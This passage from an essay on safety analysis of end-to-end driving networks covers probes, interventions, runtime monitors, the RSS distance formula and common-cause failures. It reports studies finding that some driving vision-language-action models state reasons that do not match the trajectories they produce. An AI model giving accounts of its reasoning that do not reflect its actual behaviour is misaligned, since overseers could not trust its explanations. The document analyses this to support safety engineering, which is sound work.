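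The exceptions are worrying, though. On the scale that Guo and colleagues used, the most influential irrelevant object at each moment changed the plan by 0.048 on average, slightly more than the 0.046 for an average relevant object. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets the largest of about forty values against an average. Guo and colleagues also judged relevance from perception's estimates, so an object that perception misplaced could be misclassified. But an analyst using STPA considers the worst case, and one irrelevant object may be enough to cause hard braking on a clear road with another car close behind. If the object list in the log were correct, the analyst would find no fault in perception and could not tell from the list which object the planner had responded to.

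### Three labels

An analyst can keep the benefits of the boxes without overstating what they show by giving each internal box one of three labels.

A box is *enforced by an interface* if the design requires its output to take a form with an agreed meaning, such as a list of objects with distances in metres. This definition is close to the handbook's condition for drawing an arrow. An engineer can log the output of such a box and compare it with the road, but the output may still be wrong.

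A box is *supported by tests* if there is no such interface, but someone has tested the trained network, for example with probes or interventions, and found that it behaves as the box implies. The analyst should record the network version and test conditions.

Every other box is *assumed*. This includes boxes that the analyst named after layers, program files or the usual stages of driving software.

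Arrows need labels as well, because a real output may go unused, like openpilot's displayed lane lines. For an arrow, "enforced" means only that the information reaches the next box. Whether the next box relies on it is a matter for tests. Applied to the systems discussed so far, the labels come out as follows:

| Box or arrow | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position entering the braking network of Chae and colleagues | Enforced by an interface | The designers defined the input |
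| "Perception" in that network's early layers | Assumed | Only the order of the layers suggests it |
| Perception module in UniSTPA | Enforced by an interface, if its output is readable | The developers built the module and its connections |
| Separate "prediction" inside UniSTPA's joint module | Assumed, unless the module outputs predictions | The diagram has no interface there |
| SparseDrive's planner relying on relevant objects | Supported by tests, with exceptions | Guo and colleagues removed objects and measured the effect |
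| Features passing between openpilot's vision network and policy | Assumed, as to what they mean | The connection is real, but the numbers have no agreed meaning |

The condition in the third row matters because some modular designs pass on only learned queries, which people can't read. The architecture of those designs enforces the connection between modules, but an analyst has to assume what information it carries.

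The labels determine how the analyst may use a box. If an interface enforces the box, the analyst can set a requirement for its output, such as the 105-metre detection distance, and use its log to sort failures. If tests support the box, the analyst can use it to decide which repair to try first, within the conditions tested. An assumed box is still worth drawing because it can prompt questions that a single box would not, such as whether the network confuses a piece of tyre with a shadow. But any requirement drawn from it should apply to the whole network, such as that the car must brake or steer safely around the debris. For the same reason, the analyst can close the scenario when the car passes the test on the road or in a simulator, but not when developers report that they have improved the network's "perception".

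The labels may also change when the model does. An interface normally remains after retraining, because the developers would have to redesign the model to remove it. Test results may no longer hold, since training can change how the network computes an action without changing its layers or connections. After an update, a box that was supported by tests should be labelled "assumed" again until someone repeats the tests.

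## Testing whether the divisions exist inside the network

To change an internal box's label from "assumed" to "supported by tests", an analyst needs evidence that the network's internal activations contain the variable the box is supposed to supply, and that the network's action depends on that variable in the way the supposed rule requires. A probe can provide evidence that the variable is present, but only an intervention can show that the action depends on it.

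### Reading the gap

The analyst first defines one variable with the precision of a sensor specification. For the braking car, this could be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest vehicle in the same lane at the moment the camera takes the image.

Somebody then trains a probe for it. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which is about monitoring robots that run a vision-language-action model, describes the usual recipe. The researcher feeds recorded observations through the network, stores the activations of each layer, and pairs them with the value that the variable had at that moment. The last step is to fit a linear function to these pairs. For the gap, the function would be

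estimated gap = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The driving network does not change. Lidar or a simulator supplies the true gap, and the researcher checks the probe on drives not used to fit it.

A small error on those drives isn't enough, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Three comparisons help:

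- Fit the same kind of probe to the same network before training, when its weights are still random. If that probe does equally well, training has not made the gap any easier to read.
- Shuffle the true gaps among the images and fit the probe again. If it still fits the shuffled gaps closely, it has enough freedom to memorise them, and a close fit to the real ones means little.
- Test the probe on scenes in which the car's speed is the same but the gap differs. If drivers in the recordings usually stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the gap is about 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 60 metres at 30. A probe could then do well by reading the speed and doubling it.

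Researchers prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can do little computing of its own. *General agents contain world models* points out that with a more powerful probe, it can be unclear whether the representation is in the agent, the probe or both.

Training a probe on measured distances corrects any constant error in the network's own scale. If a car brakes at 32 metres instead of 40, the probe therefore can't show whether the network overestimates distance or follows the wrong braking rule. The probe is better at finding errors that appear only in some conditions. If it is accurate on dry roads but overestimates the distance to a lorry in spray by 20 metres, spray probably affects how the network represents distance. A probe that fails in all conditions is harder to interpret, because the network may store distance in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

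A braking controller also needs more than the current gap. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) criticises earlier probes for reading only the present value of a quantity, and proposes probing for the value it would have after a candidate action. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and the car is closing at 15 metres per second. After two seconds the gap would be 10 metres without braking, but 20 metres if the car braked at 5 metres per second squared. A network could represent the current gap correctly and still have no usable estimate of either future gap.

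### Changing the gap and watching the brakes

A probe might also find the lorry's colour in the activations, but that would not show that the car brakes because of the colour. Similarly, the network may represent the gap accurately and yet brake in response to the lorry's brake lights. In ordinary traffic the car would behave much the same either way, but a car that relies on brake lights might not brake at all behind a stationary lorry with no lights on.

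An intervention can separate these explanations. The tester leaves the image alone and changes the activations so that the probe reads a different gap. The smallest change that shifts the reading by D metres is

new h = h + D × w / (w · w)

The later layers then compute an action from the altered activations. If the analyst supposes that the network follows the three-second rule, the predictions are specific:

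| True scene | Change to the reading | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 60 m, closing at 15 m/s (4 seconds) | Lower it to 40 m (2.7 seconds) | The car starts to brake |
| Gap 40 m, closing at 15 m/s (2.7 seconds) | Raise it to 60 m (4 seconds) | The car stops braking |
| Gap 60 m, closing at 5 m/s (12 seconds) | Lower it to 40 m (8 seconds) | The car still does not brake |

The test includes the scene with the slow closing speed because any disturbance might make a network brake. If the network really depends on the gap, it should brake only when the rule calls for it. For the same reason, the tester should repeat each change with a shift of equal size in a random direction, which should have much less effect. Probes for closing speed and lane position should also give the same readings before and after the change. If the readings differ, the tester has altered more than the gap.

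The tests need to include the contexts from the unsafe control actions. A network might use the gap when it follows a clean car in daylight and rely on something else when a lorry is half hidden by spray. Tests in daylight alone would not help with a loss scenario involving spray.

When the reading changes but the brakes do not respond, the later layers may not use the gap, or may use another copy of it that the tester did not alter. Repeating the test in other layers can help. When the action changes but not as predicted, either the supposed rule is wrong or the change was too crude. *General agents contain world models* raises the related worry that using such tests to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because the tests assume that the agent will behave competently when someone alters its representations. An analyst testing one variable and one rule needs to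 prove much less, but it is still wise to write down the predictions first, since it is easy to invent a rule afterwards that fits whatever the car did.

### Driving policies before a collision

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, carried out much of this programme on three models. One had learned to drive by imitation, one had learned by reinforcement learning, and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. All three receive the positions of the surrounding vehicles as input rather than camera images, so the study concerns what happens after perception.

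The probes had to predict which of 64 cells in a grid around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Jeon and colleagues compared them with probes fitted directly to the input. The networks' activations were more informative than the input, but for the imitation policy the advantage was much smaller for vehicles that were turning or reversing than for those going straight.

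They then examined simulated collisions. In the imitation policy, the probe's signal clearly concentrated around the other vehicle only in the last ten steps (one second) before impact. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, that leaves 15 metres, which is enough only for hard braking on a dry road. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed much less often, so there were fewer cases to examine.

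This is the kind of evidence that the fourth step of STPA lacks when the network is one opaque box. It suggests that the process model was late in representing other vehicles, so an engineer would examine how the policy predicts them before changing how it responds to them. But the analysis included only episodes that ended in a collision. If the policy was as late in many episodes that ended safely, lateness would explain much less. Comparing the collisions with near misses would help to settle this.

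In an intervention similar to the one for the gap, Jeon and colleagues changed an early layer's activations for another vehicle so that they represented a different future position. They then used a second probe, in a later layer, to read the policy's planned path. In some cases the change made the other vehicle's predicted path cross the car's own, and in others it corrected a mistaken prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART.

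These results suggest that the plan often depends on the prediction, although in more than a third of the cases the plan did not change. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake, the test most relevant to a loss scenario. In the published examples where the researchers inserted a random position, the plan stayed the same in one but became a zigzag in another. A changed plan is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it would be useful to know how often random positions change the plan across the same 181 cases.

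These results have two further limitations for hazard analysis. Jeon and colleagues read the plan with a probe but did not measure the executed action, so the car might not have carried out the improved plan. Their collision analysis also used a grid with cells 12.5 metres wide. Gaps of 26 and 37 metres fall in the same cell, but at a closing speed of 15 metres per second they leave 1.7 and 2.5 seconds before impact. An analyst testing a braking rule would need a finer probe.

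Other recent studies each cover part of the route from a variable to an action. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), adding or subtracting a probe's weights could change how a model described a scene in the expected way. This shows that the model used the concept when it answered, but it answered in text and did not control a car. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tests physical tasks by shifting a robot model's activations towards those from successful attempts. With this steering, the attempts that succeeded were those whose activations stayed close to the successful pattern. However, "success" is not a variable like the gap, so the result does not help an analyst separate perception from planning.

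### Displayed maps

Many driving networks output a map of detected objects alongside the action. The map is much like a probe, except that training it also shapes the network. If the map shows the lorry, the layers that produced it contained enough information to locate the lorry. This doesn't show that the steering and braking depend on that information, and the same is true of openpilot's displayed lane lines.

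The test for this dependence varies with the design. If the planner receives the map, a tester can delete the lorry from it and see whether the car still brakes, as Guo and colleagues did with objects in SparseDrive. If the map and the action come from the same earlier layers along separate branches, deleting the lorry from the map cannot affect the action, so the tester has to alter the shared activations until the lorry disappears from the map. If the car also stops braking, both branches probably depend on the same information, provided that random changes of the same size have no such effect. If only the map changes, the analyst should not use the map as evidence of what information the planner had.

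### Reasoning in words

Some vision-language-action models write a reason before they act, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", but this text may only explain the action after the fact. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that in some designs the text and the trajectory both come from shared visual features, and the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. For these designs, an analyst cannot recover the division between process model and control algorithm, which was lost when the two were merged, simply by treating the part about the pedestrian as the first and the part about slowing as the second.

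Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their reasoning while keeping the images unchanged. One edit replaced the stated decision with a different one, for example "nudge right" for "nudge left". Another deleted the text. For each edit they measured how far the planned trajectory moved on average, then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, because a network may respond to any change of wording. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

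They also compared the direction stated in the models' unedited outputs, left or right, with the side where each model's trajectory ended. The table gives the effect of each of the two edits as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the published averages.

| Model and data set | Different decision | Text deleted | Trajectory ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
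| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| ORION, DriveLM | About 0 | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text usually matches what the car does, but replacing the decision in the text changes the trajectory less than deleting the text altogether. The text and the trajectory most likely agree because both follow from the same images. An analyst who checked only for agreement would greatly overestimate how much the text affects the trajectory.

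With Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the reasoning text has almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, but replacing the decision moves the trajectory by about 0.64 metres on average. The model's usual path therefore hardly depends on its reasoning, but wrong reasoning can still push it off that path. For STPA, this makes the text a possible cause of an unsafe control action, which merits its own loss scenario, even though the text contributes little to safe actions. The average does not show how dangerous such a scenario would be, because it measures the size of the movement but not its direction, and it mixes hazardous scenes with harmless ones.

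Alpamayo's stated and actual directions match about as often as a coin toss would, but this measure may be unfair to these models. A "nudge left" around a parked truck might move the car half a metre, while a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres carries it about 10 metres to the right over the next 100. The trajectory would then end on the right even if the car had nudged left as stated. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes the general difficulty that the reasoning often refers to things in the scene, whereas the trajectory is a list of coordinates. Measuring sideways movement from the centre of the lane would be a fairer test.

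In a further experiment on AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera frames to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, along with traces such as shadows. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object as present, which is encouraging because it means the text responds to the scene. But the new trajectory did not always follow the new reasoning.

In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers inserted contradictory reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene and tested Alpamayo-1.5 on it. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either its cameras or the recent history of the car's own motion, and the researchers found no measurable influence of the text. This conflicts with the 19% that Manalu and colleagues report. The groups may have got different results because they inserted the text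 differently. Until someone runs both procedures on the same scenes, an analyst should treat the dependence as unsettled and keep the label "assumed".

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models that predicted trajectories most accurately were among the most likely to give justifications that did not fit their actions. A version trained for consistency, called Pinocchio, gave justifications that fit much better, with a seemingly small increase of about 5% in trajectory error. But training text and action to agree can also produce a model like AutoVLA, whose text is accurate but has little effect on what the car does.

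### The right action for the wrong reason

Imitation learning gives a network many chances to rely on the wrong variable. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can score well by braking when the light is on. On the road, it would not start braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this problem, in which a learner acts on something that accompanies the right cause instead of on the cause itself.

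De Haan and colleagues' remedy resembles the test for the gap. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), it separates the observations into variables, trains a policy that can run with any selection of them as causes, and then finds the right selection through trials in the environment. The number of selections doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. They had validated the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents* made the problem more manageable by focusing on one false cause, the previous action, which causes the copycat problem in driving.

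A car's own speed causes a similar difficulty in tests on recorded data. In an open-loop test, a planner proposes a path for each recorded moment and is scored on how close that path is to the one the human drove. The planner's choices never affect what happens next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that planners could reach state-of-the-art scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, using only information about the car's own motion. One such planner, AD-MLP, receives the car's present motion and past path but no view of the road.

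In an invented example, the driver holds a steady speed in 95 of 100 clips and brakes at 4 metres per second squared in the other five. A planner that always continues at the current speed has no error in the 95 clips, but in the other five it would hit whatever the driver braked for. Its position in those five is wrong by 18 metres after three seconds, so its average error over all 100 clips is 0.9 metres. A planner that detects every hazard but is always one metre out has a higher average error, 1.0 metres.

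Closed-loop tests make such shortcuts easier to expose. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that a learner with this problem typically has a low error on recorded data but performs poorly once it is in control. The paper's method looks for false causes by changing the learner's starting state. It was demonstrated on two simple control problems, CartPole and Reacher, but a tester of driving networks could use the same idea. To check for the copycat problem, the tester could start one run with the car stationary at a green light and another with the car already moving at the same place. If the moving car drives on and the stationary car never sets off, the network is probably choosing its action from the car's previous motion.

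Jeon and colleagues found a less expected shortcut in closed-loop simulation. They randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 scenes, which should have made driving easier. With no other vehicles left, the policies ran off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although training on more data reduced the effect. The policies may have learned to use other vehicles as a guide to where the road goes. An analyst who thinks of hazards mainly as things to hit could easily leave out the unsafe control action "the network steers off the road when no other vehicle is in view".

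Ordinary closed-loop scores can hide these problems too, because most simulated scenes resemble the recordings they come from. A test needs to separate the true cause from whatever usually accompanies it. For the braking car, the test might include a stationary lorry with no brake lights, or a short gap at a speed where drivers normally keep a long one.

### Does a good controller have to contain a model?

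This testing might be unnecessary if theory guaranteed that any competent controller contains a process model. The best-known argument for such a guarantee is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

In the theorem, an outcome depends on the state of a system and on what a regulator does. The temperature of a room, for example, depends on the weather and the heating. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by the outcome's entropy. If the regulator chooses at random in some weather between two settings that lead to different temperatures, it could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the setting that leads to the temperature that is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state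 of the system. It may still choose at random between settings with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, each state leads to exactly one action, and they call this mapping a model of the system.

The good regulator theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator that takes the same action in every state can satisfy it. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because it considers only how predictable the outcome is. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score perfectly, and a car that hits every lorry would be as good a regulator as one that hits none.

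Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, raises the most important objection for an end-to-end network. The theorem's proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly. Even a repaired proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then acts on it, and the regulator need not do this internally. In the earlier notation for the braking car, the theorem would show that F behaves like some f followed by some g, which an analyst already knows.

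Wentworth also proves a stronger result, in which the controller really must store a model. It has four conditions:

- The controller makes optimal decisions.
- It receives some information early and has to keep it until later information arrives.
- Storing information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The later information can pose many different problems, enough for any difference in what the controller should believe about the system to affect some decision.

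The controller must then store the equivalent of a full probability distribution over the system's possible states. This is closer to what an analyst wants, because the model would be in the memory, even if its format remained unknown. But a driving network seldom meets the conditions. It is not optimal, it may store far more than it needs, and driving does not involve every problem that could reveal a difference between two distributions.

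Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, but the observer supplies the model. They call a regulator good if, from suitable starting conditions, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of acceptable states. An observer can then interpret each of the regulator's internal states as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions that can occur alongside that state, and these beliefs change consistently as new information arrives. The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one internal state, so the observer can credit it with an unchanging belief that all is well. Virgo and colleagues accept that this interpretation is possible but not very sensible.

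The theorem implies that an analyst can always describe a car that keeps its distance as having beliefs about the gap, so being able to describe it that way is no evidence for drawing a separate box for those beliefs.

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and co-authors, sets a higher standard, because the world model must predict how the real environment responds to actions. The proof extracts this model from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose an action sometimes leads to a certain result. One goal is for the result to occur at most k times in n attempts, and the other is for it to occur more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the more likely one. The experimenter repeats the choice with different values of k to find where the agent switches goals. At that point, k divided by n is roughly the probability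 of the result.

If P is the true probability, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

where n is now the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle, and d is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an agent with n = 101 and d = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most about 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is at most about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. The agent could therefore be very competent and have no representation of the event at all. Many hazards depend on events of this kind, such as a vehicle ahead stopping dead on a motorway.

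The theorem also applies only to agents that are competent at goals that take several steps. Richens and co-authors prove that an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results need not contain any model of its environment. Imitation training often scores each action separately, so it does not guarantee competence at longer goals, although a network that closely copies good drivers may acquire some.

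Even where the theorem applies, the world model need not be a separate part of the agent. The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices, regardless of how the agent computes them. One agent might predict the result of each action and pick the best, while another looks up the same choices in an enormous table. An experimenter would extract the same world model from both, but only the first has a component that an engineer could inspect or replace. Richens and co-authors say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

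*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Cifuentes, extends the result to agents that cannot see everything, and makes the gap between a world model and a process model even clearer. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An optimal agent can pursue the goals in the proof by choosing its first move correctly and then moving at random, and it may reach a goal without detecting it. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It might therefore not apply to a car, which has to brake in time.

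## Setting requirements outside the network

No theorem guarantees that a driving network contains an estimate of the gap that an analyst could set a requirement for, and every internal box may still be labelled "assumed" after testing. But the analyst can write requirements for things that engineers measure or build outside the network. These can limit the network's output, restrict the conditions in which it operates, or give another component the authority to slow the car, stop it or replace the network's command.

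A limit on output is the easiest requirement to enforce, because ordinary software can compare a number with a maximum. But it catches only commands that would be dangerous in any situation. A limit such as openpilot's on steering can block a violent swerve, but it can't apply the brakes when the network fails to.

Limits on operating conditions keep the network out of situations where it has performed badly. After the test flights in the simulated forest, an analyst might write, "The drone shall not take off in wind above 4.5 metres per second." Something outside the network then has to measure the wind. The analyst also needs a requirement for wind that rises during the flight, such as landing at the nearest clear spot. That landing shouldn't depend on a policy that flies badly in wind.

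Neither kind of requirement helps if the car fails to brake behind a lorry on a clear day while operating within all its limits. Only a component that detects the lorry and can operate the brakes would prevent a crash.

### The monitor as a second controller

A runtime monitor that brakes for lorries needs feedback about them, a process model with the gap and the speeds, and a rule for when to intervene. This makes it a controller, so it gets its own box in the diagram, like the supervisor that Negri proposes for Amazon's warehouse robots.

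If the monitor fails to brake, an engineer can trace the cause to the feedback, the process model, the rule or the control path, as they could in a modular stack but not in an end-to-end network.

This works only if developers build the monitor with readable interfaces. A second neural network that takes in the camera images and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" might prevent many crashes, but the analyst would then have to explain two opaque networks instead of one.

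Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design with more than one process model. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, says it duplicates both the sensors and the "world models" that represent the car's surroundings. If the two models disagree about a lorry, an engineer knows that at least one of them is wrong.

### A distance check

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published a rule that a monitor could use. They developed it at Mobileye as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is the gap at which the follower can still avoid a collision if the leader suddenly brakes hard:

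d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed and t is the follower's response time. The formula allows the follower to accelerate at up to a during that time and assumes that it then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the leader. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the follower and 8 for the leader.

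| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 |
| Follower's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25 |
| Safe distance | | 40.4 |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the follower has up to the response time to react. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that always does this never hits the leader. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and from then the required braking keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the follower stops. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

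The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than B and never reverses. A leader that runs into a stationary lorry decelerates at much more than 8 metres per second squared, so the guarantee does not cover that case. An engineer could cover it by treating every leader as already stationary, which raises the safe distance to 65.4 metres. If all cars were 5 metres long and kept that gap, a lane would carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such cautious values would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to set the numbers.

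The numbers used in the formula also determine how often the monitor overrides the network. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the lorry at 15, the formula gives a safe distance of 121 metres. The network's own three-second rule starts braking only at 45 metres, so the monitor would take over long before then. Assuming that the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared instead of 4 reduces the safe distance to about 70 metres, but a wet road may not allow such hard braking.

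The monitor can apply the formula reliably only if it measures the gap correctly. Suppose it uses the same cameras as the network and overestimates the gap by 25%, like the car that brakes at 32 metres. With both cars at 20 metres per second, it reads a true gap of 35 metres as 43.75. Because this is more than 40.4, the monitor does not intervene, and it would not do so until the true gap shrank to 32.3 metres. If the leader braked at 8 metres per second squared from a true gap of 35 metres, the following car would hit it at about 6.6 metres per second, even if the following car responded exactly as the formula assumes. A radar that measured 35 metres would have triggered the monitor before the leader braked.

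### A neural network in formation flight

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe their analysis as the first STPA of a neural-network controller bounded by a monitor. The team, led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, analyzed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman is a specially adapted F-16 or Learjet that represents an unmanned aircraft but carries a safety pilot.

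The monitor is called a run-time assurance (RTA) system. It has to keep the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside the permitted airspace. The main boxes in the wingman's control structure are:

| Controller | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Position reports for both aircraft | Desired pitch, roll, yaw and speed |
| RTA system | The same reports, and the network's command | The network's command, or the closest safe one |
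| Envelope protection monitor | The same reports, and any request from the pilot to take over | A signal that selects the pilot's commands |
| Safety pilot | The same reports, the view outside and status messages | Flight commands, and requests to take over |
| Control selector | Commands from the RTA system and the pilot, and the selection signal | One of the two commands, to the aircraft |

The envelope protection monitor checks the aircraft's own motion, such as its angle of attack and the load on its structure. If a value leaves the permitted range, the monitor gives control to the pilot.

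The RTA system acts as a filter. At each step it looks for the command closest to the network's that keeps every safety margin from shrinking too fast. If h is a margin, the condition is

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with the margin. With α(h) = 0.5h, for example, a wingman with 100 metres to spare may use up its margin at 50 metres per second. With 10 metres to spare it may do so at only 5, and at the limit the margin may not shrink at all. The margin also has to account for speed, because a wingman exactly at the minimum distance but closing fast can no longer avoid crossing it.

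Hobbs and colleagues list unsafe control actions for both the network and the RTA system. One unsafe action by the network is to issue a command that would bring the aircraft too close together, make the wingman lose control, take it out of its airspace, or harm the pilot or aircraft. In the one scenario they give for this action, training did not take the safety constraints into account. The developers must therefore penalise violations of the desirable limits during training, use the RTA system during training, or both.

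For an unsafe command from the RTA system, they give nine scenarios. They do not sort these under STPA's usual headings, but the following four fit them well:

| Why the RTA system sends an unsafe command | Kind of cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A position report is wrong | Feedback | Check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if one is unreasonable |
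| The command leads into the lead's jet wash, which the system does not represent | Process model | The safety pilot watches for such paths |
| The calculation is faulty | Control algorithm | Duplicate the calculation, check its result, or have the pilot ready to take over |
| The system sends feet per second but the selector expects knots | Control path | Use the units that the selector expects |

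If the units are mismatched, a command for 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) would be interpreted as a command for 500 knots. An engineer can find that error by reading two interface specifications, but "training did not take the safety constraints into account" could mean many things.

The RTA system can also fail to issue a needed command. In one scenario, someone turns it off during the flight and turns it back on when the aircraft are already too close, so it cannot find a safe command. The interface must therefore check the separation first and warn the crew. The system can also issue a command late if its calculation overruns the time available, so the calculation must finish within a set part of each cycle.

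The main requirement is that the RTA system corrects any network command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of its airspace. Engineers can test this without the network by feeding the RTA system bad commands from a script. Hobbs and colleagues plan such tests, as well as flights with the network in control.

The paper describes run-time assurance (RTA) as completely independent of the primary controller, but in this design both rely on the same position reports. Its table lists the resulting problem, in which an incorrect report leads the network and the RTA system to produce an unsafe command together. The check against history would catch a position that jumps by a kilometre, but probably not one that has been wrong by 60 metres since take-off. The envelope protection monitor also uses these reports, and it does not check separation.

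That leaves the safety pilot, who can judge the distance by looking out of the window. No other controller has this feedback, so the arrangement is sound for a test flight. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another way to measure the distance, such as a radar on the wingman.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Some invented rates show how much a shared cause matters. Suppose the braking network fails to brake in 1 in 10,000 encounters with a slower vehicle, and the monitor fails to intervene in 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen in

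1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of the network's failures have a cause, such as spray on a shared camera, that also disables the monitor. The joint rate is then

1/10,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) = about 5 in a million,

or roughly 50 times higher. Making the monitor itself a hundred times more reliable would barely change this figure, since almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A separate sensor that reduced the 5% to 1% would cut the joint rate by nearly 80%.

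Developers have a strong reason to assume independence, because testing for very rare failures takes a long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. With separate sensing subsystems, they argue, about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) multiplies the failure rates of two independent sensing systems. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. If 5% of one system's failures also affected the other, both would fail together about once in 200,000 hours. That is only four times the paper's figure for human drivers, who cause an injury crash once in 50,000 hours.

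*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a Mobileye presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes a primary system that, for example, predicts where the lane is, a guardian that checks the prediction, and a fallback that makes its own. The car uses the fallback's prediction only when the guardian rejects the primary's. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail in the same hour is at most about 3 in a million. The presentation's theorem explicitly assumes this independence.

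An engineer can estimate the shared fraction by collecting the network's failures and replaying them through the monitor. If the monitor caught all of 100 failures, the shared fraction could still be about 3%. As with the drone's test flights, showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures, all of them caught. At the rates above, the network would take about 30 million encounters to produce that many. Most would therefore have to come from a simulator that accurately reproduces causes such as spray.

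*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a real case of a weakness shared by a network and its failure detector. The network, TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. As a fallback, the aircraft slows whenever the detector judges an image to be unsafe. With the detector, the share of starting states that led to a failure fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. But yellow lines on one test runway confused TaxiNet, and the detector predicted these failures poorly because the training data contained no such runway. Another version of the fallback estimates the aircraft's position by GPS, which the lines can't affect.

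### What developers say they use

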